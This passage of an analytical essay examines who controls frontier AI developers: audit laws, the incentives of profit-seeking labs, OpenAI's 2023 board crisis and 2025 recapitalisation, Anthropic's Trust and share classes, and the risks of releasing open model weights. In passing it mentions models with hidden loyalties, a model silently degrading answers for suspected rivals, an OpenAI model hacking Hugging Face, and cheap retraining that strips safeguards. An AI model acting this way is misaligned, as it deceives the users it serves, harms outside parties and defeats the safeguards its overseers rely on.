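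Staff may be the only people who know about a problem. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. New York's law has no such protection. Anonymity would give staff little protection in the project Kokotajlo describes, because only a few dozen people would know enough to report anything.

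Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies claim. A law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could compare a company's summaries with the evidence behind them, as METR did in August, and the company couldn't cancel the requirement on its own. The first audits are due in 2028, and OpenAI aims to have built what Altman calls a true automated AI researcher by March of that year.

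## What the profit motive adds

An auditor can find out what a company knows about a model, but the company's directors still decide when to release it. The fifth premise is that profit-seeking owners make worse decisions about this than other owners would. There is a sound economic reason to believe this, but it applies even more to a small lab than to Google.

### A disaster bigger than the company

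As an illustration, suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can release a powerful model now or test it for another six months. Releasing it now would earn the firm an extra $50 billion but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $500 trillion, roughly the combined wealth of the world's households. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $500 trillion, or $500 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That leaves the firm with an expected gain of $49 billion, so it releases the model now.

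An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal. Courts usually make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but a bankrupt firm can't pay. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. In the example, the firm would accept any added risk below 5%, because 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. If nobody else gained from early release, society would want the firm to stop at 0.01%, a risk 500 times smaller. Customers would also gain, but their gains would have to exceed $450 billion to justify the release.

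Small firms have even less to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion would count an expected loss of only $10 million, and no level of risk would deter it, because $50 billion is more than the company is worth. A risk of 1.25% would be enough to deter an incumbent worth $4 trillion. Limited losses are therefore a reason to worry about profit-seeking developers in general, but little reason to single out the largest.

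The calculation leaves out that a firm's managers would suffer in the disaster along with everyone else. This should make them more careful than financial incentives alone would. But they might also persuade themselves that the risk is closer to zero than to 0.1%, and with $50 billion at stake, they have a strong motive to do so.

### The same decision under other owners

A nonprofit with a duty to humanity would count everyone's losses, while a government that cared only about its own country would count only the losses there. If that country, like the United States, produced about a quarter of world output, and it suffered a quarter of the damage, its government's expected loss would be $125 billion.

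| Owner | Losses it counts | Expected loss | Releases early for $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm worth $1 trillion | Its own value | $1 billion | Yes |
| State with a quarter of world output | Its own country's | $125 billion | No |
| Nonprofit serving humanity | Everyone's | $500 billion | No |

The firm would clearly be the worst of the three owners if only money were at stake, but a government would want the model mainly for military advantage. The United States spends $125 billion on its armed forces in less than two months, so a president who expected the model to secure a lead over China would probably go ahead.

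The nonprofit might also go ahead if it needed the $50 billion to pay for its next training run. Suppose its directors believe that without the money they will fall behind a careless rival, and that this would raise the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The expected loss would be $1 trillion, twice the loss from releasing early, so they release the model to reduce the risk to humanity. They may be right, but every developer can make the same calculation about its rivals, and people whose careers depend on staying ahead are badly placed to check it.

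### Why anyone trusts a nonprofit

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation of why nonprofits exist. Someone who pays to send food to hungry children abroad can't see whether it arrives, so a company could deliver half of it and keep the difference. Families choosing a nursing home for a confused parent have a similar problem. Hansmann called this contract failure, because the buyer can't check whether the seller kept the bargain.

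A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control the organization. They therefore gain less by cheating buyers, who have more reason to trust them. The same rule gives managers less reason to keep costs down. It also prevents the nonprofit from selling shares, which makes it harder to raise capital.

Some evidence suggests that the rule improves quality. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. In 40 studies every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes, and in three they all favoured the for-profit homes. The other 39 had mixed results. The nonprofit homes did better on average, but many were no better than for-profit ones.

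Much of this applies to AI. A customer can tell whether a program written by a model works, but not whether the model has a hidden loyalty or would help someone build a weapon. Hansmann's point about capital also fits OpenAI, whose founders gave up on paying for compute with donations.

His theory is about cheated buyers, though, and most victims of an AI disaster wouldn't have bought anything. A customer who understood the models perfectly might still choose a cheaper, riskier one, because strangers would bear most of the risk. Forbidding a nonprofit's directors to take the surplus removes one motive for recklessness, but the nonprofit will protect those strangers only if its mission includes them and somebody enforces the mission.

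### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI designed its 2019 structure to take investors' money without giving them control. Investors in its subsidiary could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit parent, whose board also governed the subsidiary (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

The cap did little to discourage an early release. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and a hundredfold return on that would be $100 billion. An investor with most of that sum still to earn would want another $50 billion from an early release just as much as an investor without a cap would. The cap would have mattered if AGI had made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, because the nonprofit would then have received most of the money.

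OpenAI's investors could not outvote its board, which could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had removed him, lost their seats (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

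The employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to give in, although no one had the legal power to overrule it, because the board would otherwise have been left governing a lab with almost no staff. Profit was part of the reason. Many employees held stakes in the subsidiary and expected to sell some of them soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft had billions invested and could offer everyone a job.

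Murray and Andhov's conclusion that commercial interests prevailed over the founding mission is probably too simple. The directors complained about Altman's honesty, gave the staff almost no examples, and only reportedly acted out of concern for safety. A popular leader might have taken the staff of a pure charity with him too. The episode is better evidence that a board can't govern a lab whose researchers have other jobs to go to.

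Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think that such boards tend to defeat their own purpose. Gioino describes their comparison with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later got rid of all its ice-cream businesses.

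Fried says that OpenAI directors who thought Altman couldn't be trusted with safety ended up leaving him in charge of a company with fewer people worried about safety. He and Reiter know of only three for-profit businesses that have had guardians able to override investors, and Anthropic is the third. The guardians lost in both cases where they used their power against the people with the money, though three companies are too few to show that the design always fails.

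### The recapitalisation of 2025

OpenAI later sought to replace the capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. Under its first plan, announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general who enforce charity law in California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

The two states let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company's shares but chooses all of its directors. Murray and Andhov put Microsoft's stake at 27% and the combined stake of other investors and employees at 47%.

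The attorneys general attached conditions. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. In the earlier example, the first condition would require the directors to ignore the $50 billion. Anthropic's directors have no equivalent duty.

These powers are a weak check because nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation would mostly be overruling itself. Fried told Gioino that Altman had picked the current board, and Fried didn't expect it to do anything drastic soon. He worries more about future directors who might, and sees no better restraint on them than there was in 2023. He also thinks that if the terms made it hard to sell shares to the public, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax them.

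The Foundation also has a financial reason to want high profits. In May 2026, AP put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, which would make the Foundation's 26% stake worth about $220 billion. Every grant the Foundation hopes to make depends on that stake. It would spend the money on charity, but it gains from an early release in proportion to its stake, as any other shareholder does.

Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost control altogether. They had authority over the plan only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. This is an advantage of nonprofit status, since state officials have no comparable authority over a company that started with ordinary investors.

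### Musk v. OpenAI

Private donors have had less success than the two states. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for the charitable purpose it was given for. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages for charity and an end to the for-profit structure. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

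OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't have sole control.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether anyone had wrongly profited from it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

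Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In 2017, when the lab was still a nonprofit, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return was affecting their decisions.

### Anthropic's Trust before the share offering

Anthropic began as a business with outside investors, so it had to build its restraints into the company itself. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They must also consider the people the company's conduct affects.

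This protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. In a listed company, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors balance the two only if they together hold about $2 million of stock, and a court will normally accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue on this ground unless they are shareholders.

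Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

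By October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but it had left one of them empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break ties. If the two groups had split, Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote, though the Trust could have prevented this at any time by appointing a fourth director.

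Fried and Reiter report that a large enough majority of investors could also end the Trust and remove its directors. loops found no such power in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Fried likes this "kill switch" because guardians who fear removal won't push investors too far. That makes the company easier to run, but it is a serious flaw if the Trust's job is to stop a very profitable release, because the Trust would be weakest when the most money was at stake.

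### Who can overrule the Trust now

The Trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic published the filing, which gives the company five classes of shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains what each class does.

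| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

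The company warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Shareholders who want faster profits therefore can't dismiss the directors or force a sale, and they would now need the founders to reach a majority of the general vote against the Trust.

The founders are now the main counterweight to the Trust. Their share lets them elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. ifeng.com's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that for one "designated" seat among the Trust's four, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice, or its removal of a director without cause, and put the question to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq allows this because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from the rule that such committees be independent.

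The Trust can fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three. If the committee objects to the Trust's candidate for the seventh seat, the employees decide who has the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, whereas Anthropic has given its own employees a formal vote. Many of them own shares whose value would depend on the result.

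Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its influence comes mainly from choosing directors. In October its members were the head of a global health charity, a national-security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Their backgrounds support this view, although a member doesn't need to be an AI researcher to question the timing of a release.

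The founders' share will lapse after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company. Shareholders will then elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The board will also divide into three groups that face election in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder. Until the share lapses, the Trust can restrain the founders only if the employees don't side with them.

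None of these rules reduces the amount of money Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, paying for the computing would take almost twelve years' revenue. Anthropic is growing quickly and had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, which makes the commitments easier to meet. But even directors who ignored their shareholders would have to think hard about delaying a profitable model, and so would the directors of a nonprofit with the same contracts.

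### Many shareholders or one government

Bostrom (2025) thinks shareholders may be better owners of AGI than a government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with shares on sale to people and governments around the world. The host country would promise not to seize the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom compares this mainly with a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

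He argues that an American state project would be less fair because it would exclude about 95.8% of the world's people from ownership, since only 4.2% live in the United States. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in the national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

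The difference is small, and it partly depends on Bostrom's guess at how unequally people own shares. The comparison also equates money with influence. A poor American would have one vote over a national project, like everyone else, but almost no say in a company that allocates votes by shares. Bostrom replies that democratic control of a secret project can't be taken for granted. Harry Truman, Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president, learned of the atomic bomb project only after Roosevelt died.

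Bostrom also expects wide ownership to reduce conflict. If Chinese investors owned part of an American AGI company, China's leaders would have something to lose by sabotaging it. They might also race a little less hard, though he admits that they would probably keep their own projects. A company and a government could each check the other, whereas a state project would give the government both kinds of power.

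Wide ownership could even reduce the externality. Suppose the firm's shareholders also own $100 trillion of other assets that the disaster would destroy. Their expected loss on those assets is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, twice the gain from early release. They should therefore want the firm to wait, for a reason that doesn't apply to a founder whose whole fortune is in the firm.

But the shareholders would need to know about the risk and have enough votes to act on it. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose more, but its shareholders may still have too few votes. Since Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, ordinary investors have been able to buy a little of the company, which is close to what Bostrom wanted, yet its seven founders have a majority of the general vote. Bostrom recommends spreading both profits and votes widely, but his own illustration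 includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. He also notes that a few people control Alphabet and Meta, both public companies.

Protecting the company from seizure causes a more serious problem. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, selling shares to political and business elites who would then oppose nationalisation, and perhaps giving groups of foreign governments the power to switch the data centres off. These measures would help an honest company resist a power-hungry president, but they would work equally well if the president were honest and the company power-hungry. In his model the government could still halt a dangerous product, but elites who owned shares would have a financial reason to oppose the halt too.

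Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Much would then depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. He suggests that government officials might have to work inside the company, but the more closely the officials and the company worked together, the less each could check the other. In the extreme version of his model, the government would help a single company buy up or suppress its rivals, creating the concentration that OpenAI's founders feared. He does not favor either that version or one with several companies.

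His proposal usefully corrects the idea that public ownership is automatically safer. It is stronger as an argument against a secret state project than as an argument for existing companies, because their public shareholders have money at stake but hardly any control.

### Control without profit

Some people want control more than money. In May 2023 Altman told US senators that he had no equity in OpenAI. When the board dismissed him six months later, he fought to get the job back. The desire to run the most important company in his field seems to explain this better than any indirect financial interest he may have had through his investments in many other technology companies. Musk's demand for initial control in 2017 wasn't obviously about money either, and he asked for the damages in his lawsuit to go to charity.

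Altman told the jury that OpenAI's founders didn't think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". This objection applies as much to the head of a nonprofit or a state as to the head of a company. Most people who have seized power over a country had no shareholders to satisfy. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that moneymaking could be a fairly harmless outlet for such ambitions, since it was better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". A firm that wants revenue has to sell something customers will pay for, and it loses money if they leave, which may not matter to a leader who wants only control.

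Keynes's point weakens if AI becomes powerful enough that wealth can buy control directly. The profit motive and the desire for power would then push an owner in the same direction.

Anthropic's founders have separated the two motives unusually clearly. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the share that carries their 50.1% of the vote pays nothing and doesn't shrink when they give their other shares away. According to KSL, the company describes them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Sutskever and Brockman rejected a similar assurance from Musk because they doubted that he would give up control later. Anthropic's arrangement is safer than Musk's, since at least four of the seven founders have to agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

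## Whether releasing model weights reduces the danger

A developer, whether a company, a charity or a state, has to decide who may use its best model and on what terms. Releasing the weights permanently gives up that control, because other people can then retrain the model and ignore the developer's wishes.

OpenAI's founders hoped that sharing AI widely would protect people from one another as well as from Google. In a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman argued that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He warned that nothing could counteract a single very powerful AI if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it. Brockman made much the same case to *Wired* a few months later. The argument assumes that people with the same model can defend themselves about as easily as others can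 attack them.

Releasing weights also frees users from depending on one supplier. Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently worsening answers for suspected rivals couldn't have worked on a model that customers ran on their own machines. But release frees governments in the same way. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, it could decline the sale. A government with a good enough open model doesn't need a supplier's agreement, and can retrain the model if it refuses an order.

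Outsiders can study a released model more closely than one they can only use through a company's service. They can examine its internal workings, see how it behaves after retraining, and repeat one another's tests on exactly the same weights years later. They cannot repeat METR's work inside Anthropic this way. But outsiders can learn little about the training data from the weights, and they might test a model extensively without finding a well-hidden loyalty. A developer can also publish one model and keep a better one for itself.

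### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The oldest objection to OpenAI's plan is in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015, six days after the lab's launch. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving that team enough of a lead to finish its tests. But if Dr. Good publishes the work, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch it on.

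When model weights are released, the danger depends on the most careless person who has a copy. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of being dangerously careless. The chance that at least one of them is would be about 6% with three developers and 87% with a hundred.

Alexander granted that openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI, provided that AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he didn't think the danger was very serious in that case, because a government that noticed a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself would probably step in. A company could overtake the government before it reacted only if the company's AI improved extremely fast, and then other people's AIs would have no time to catch up and restrain it.

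That leaves out the cases in between. A lead might grow over several months, slowly enough for a released model to help rivals but much too fast for a court case. Alexander also assumed that the government and the company would be on opposite sides, but a president who wanted to stay in office illegally might prefer to work with the company.

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to it and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever agreed that if AI went from weak to superhuman very quickly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He concluded that the lab should become less open as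 it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes, and Musk replied "Yup."

Sutskever answered the safety objection to sharing by proposing that the lab stop sharing when it got close to AGI. This would give up the founders' protection against concentrated power when a lab's control over its models matters most. The public would still be promised the benefits, but could not enforce that promise.

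Alexander has since become neutral. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he explains that he and other early critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model run their own frontier lab. But training turned out to need enormous amounts of compute, so people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare.

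The claim that people who download a model cannot improve on it is slightly too strong, because retraining a model for a narrow purpose, such as removing its safeguards, is fairly cheap. Training a successor is still expensive. Dr. Amoral now needs a data centre to do it, so he would have to be a large company or a state. But if AI comes to do most AI research, anyone who has a data centre and downloads the best model will also have the equivalent of a frontier lab's research staff, and the 2015 objection would apply to them again.

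### What the weights are worth without chips

Alexander is reassured about safety because compute is expensive. But that expense also makes releasing model weights a poor way to spread power, because people who can't afford to improve on a model can't compete with its owner for long.

Many people can't run the best open models. Semafor reported that the most capable version of Kimi K3 needs a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars. Moonshot, its developer, recommends 64 chips. A company with 100,000 similar chips could get roughly 1,500 times as much work out of the same weights as a start-up with 64. If the work is AI research or hacking, that difference may matter more than having the same model.

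Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that free weights save a company the fixed cost of research and development, but not the cost of answering each request. Moonshot itself didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand for K3 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

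In January 2018, Karpathy warned Musk that OpenAI's published research might be helping Google "for free". A finished model is even easier to use than a research paper. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can rent out an open model without paying to train it.

Releasing model weights moves some power from the developer to the owners of data centres. Customers still benefit, because they can take the same weights to another host if the first one raises its prices or changes its terms. Governments with their own data centres benefit even more. Individuals get much less of the "individual empowerment" that Altman promised in 2015. They can run small models on their own devices, but those are well behind the frontier.

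### Why developers stop releasing

Meta was for years the largest company to release the weights of its best models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta didn't sell access to AI models, so giving away its Llama models didn't undercut its revenue the way it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because superintelligence would raise safety concerns. The main models in its next family, Muse, have been closed since the first one came out in April 2026.

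Meta still releases some open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives its Muse Glimmer as an example of an open model small enough for a personal device. But most of the capable open models he lists are Chinese. Safety may have been a real reason for Meta's shift away from open releases. The shift also fits the company's interests, since Meta was investing heavily in building strong models, which are worth more as products than weak ones.

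The Chinese company Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed, but in July 2026 it said it would release the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen 3.8. thezvi thinks the company gave in because its models weren't good enough to compete with other closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, gives a similar explanation for Chinese labs in general. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), he says they first released their models because they needed users, attention and feedback.

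Companies that are behind therefore have good reasons to release their weights, while the leader has good reasons not to. Voluntary release is an unreliable remedy for a decisive lead because the firm whose model others most need would give up the most by sharing it. Followers' releases do limit what the leader can charge for older abilities, but they have no effect on a model that no one else can match yet.

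A government could change those incentives by requiring release or paying for it. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country's AI industry to open models in the week of K3's announcement, though he also spoke of the need for control. He could reverse that policy if an open model seemed dangerous to his government.

### Would open models leave AGI to the state?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that successful open models could concentrate AI in the hands of governments. In a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in things like chips and data centres. He described one probable outcome of a world dominated by such models as "full AI communism", in which AI would become a public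 good that the state provides as infrastructure.

Ball didn't explain why investment would fall. Lambert's explanation is that strong open models reduce what closed labs can charge. The labs then have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors who expect lower profits give them less money. Suppose a lab has to recover $5 billion from a model before a free one matches it. If the free model takes a year to catch up, the lab needs to earn about $417 million a month after running costs, but if it takes four months, the lab needs $1.25 billion a month.

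If private funding ran out, only governments might be able to pay for frontier training. Ball says that while he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing between $10 billion and several hundred billion. Start-ups would have trained models there at subsidised rates and then given them away. The supporters told him that AI could progress in no other way. If they were right, trying to take AGI away from private companies would put it under the control of a government, which also has an army.

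Lambert agrees that open models will slow the frontier labs, but he considers this good for society because more businesses could use AI, a few labs would control less of the decision-making, and everyone would have more time to deal with new abilities. He doesn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic to collapse. thezvi adds that open models also speed up the frontier by letting everyone build on one another's work, but he thinks that if all frontier models had to be open, the loss of profit would probably matter more.

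Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) reply in *America Should Out-Open China* that nobody called Linux communist. Companies pay programmers to improve this free operating system because they make money from what runs on it. Nvidia has a similar reason to fund open models, because they give people something to run on its chips. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open model in October. That is about a sixth of $5 billion, the low end of Amodei's forecast for training a single frontier model. Another difference from Linux, which grew through many small contributions, is that a training run needs most of its money at once.

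Investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts almost four months after K3's weights came out, which isn't what we would expect from Ball's argument. They evidently expected to make money from closed models even with free ones a few months behind. The argument could still be right if the lag shrank to weeks, because a lab would then have almost no time to charge extra for being first.

### Marginal risk

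Ball was less worried about the immediate danger. He thought models as good as K3 made the world "a bit more dangerous", but not enough for anyone to notice. People who study open models call this added danger the marginal risk, measured against what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. The marginal risk is close to zero when a model explains something that is in every microbiology textbook, but may be much higher if it can work out why a novice's experiment failed and fix the problem.

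In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to measure the marginal risk of open models. They say researchers should name a specific threat, find out how much harm already occurs and how well existing defences work, and then measure how much risk the open model adds. Researchers should also consider how easily people could adapt their defences. They concluded that the research available at the time was too limited to measure this marginal risk.

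Whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones depends mostly on safeguards. A closed developer can filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and no one monitors how the model is used. thezvi relayed users' reports that K3 had no biology safeguards to remove. Before Moonshot released the weights, he guessed there was about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake.

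Marginal risk is the right measure for judging a single release, but it can mislead when developers keep releasing models. Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% over that of the models already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet after ten releases the expected harm is 63% higher. Someone has to decide how much total harm is acceptable, but no developer is responsible for doing so.

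The measure also has to account for what defenders gain. In computer security they may gain a lot, because a model that finds a flaw can help to fix it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and repair flaws, so if open models reach the same level four months later, some of the flaws will already be gone. Defenders could be much worse off in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

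Alexander nevertheless argues against fighting over a ban now. He expects governments to react strongly to the first serious harm, as they did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments would restrict them long before the internet became unusable. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He thinks AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack will probably kill few people but alarm everyone.

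Alexander admits that there might be no attacks while AI goes from somewhat useful to extremely useful for attackers. This risk depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness every four months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance of three years without one, and the first warning might be a catastrophe. If someone attempts one every year on average, the chance is only 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking would alert people to the danger anyway.

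Even a quick reaction would come too late for the models people had already downloaded. An American ban also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, so the plan works only if China's government becomes alarmed at about the same time.

Some of these predictions may soon be tested. In July, thezvi considered K3 much less worrying than Anthropic's Mythos, which could combine many steps of an attack by itself, and expected an open model to reach Mythos's level by the end of the year. Lambert predicted that same month that releasing a model like Mythos would do relatively minor harm, but warned that this wouldn't remain true of stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are now public, has since matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests.

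### The letter of July 2026

K3 also set off a political dispute. On 17 July David Sacks, a prominent AI adviser to President Trump, used the model to argue against controls that he blamed partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Three days later, Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, described officials pushing for a ban, though it would be almost impossible to enforce because people could download the models.

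Twenty-five companies and organisations answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They wanted the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, pay for shared training resources and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also asked it not to treat all distillation as theft.

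The signers acknowledged that a developer can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". A recent event supported their argument. An OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, as Artzi (2026) recalled a few days later in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

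The comparison between open model weights and open-source software is less convincing. Programmers can find a mistake in source code by reading it, then send everyone a corrected version. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a user who wants a dangerous ability has no reason to install an update that removes it.

The first signers of the open-weights letter had obvious interests at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hadn't signed, would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, left alone to defend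 a business model that all three still depended on. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

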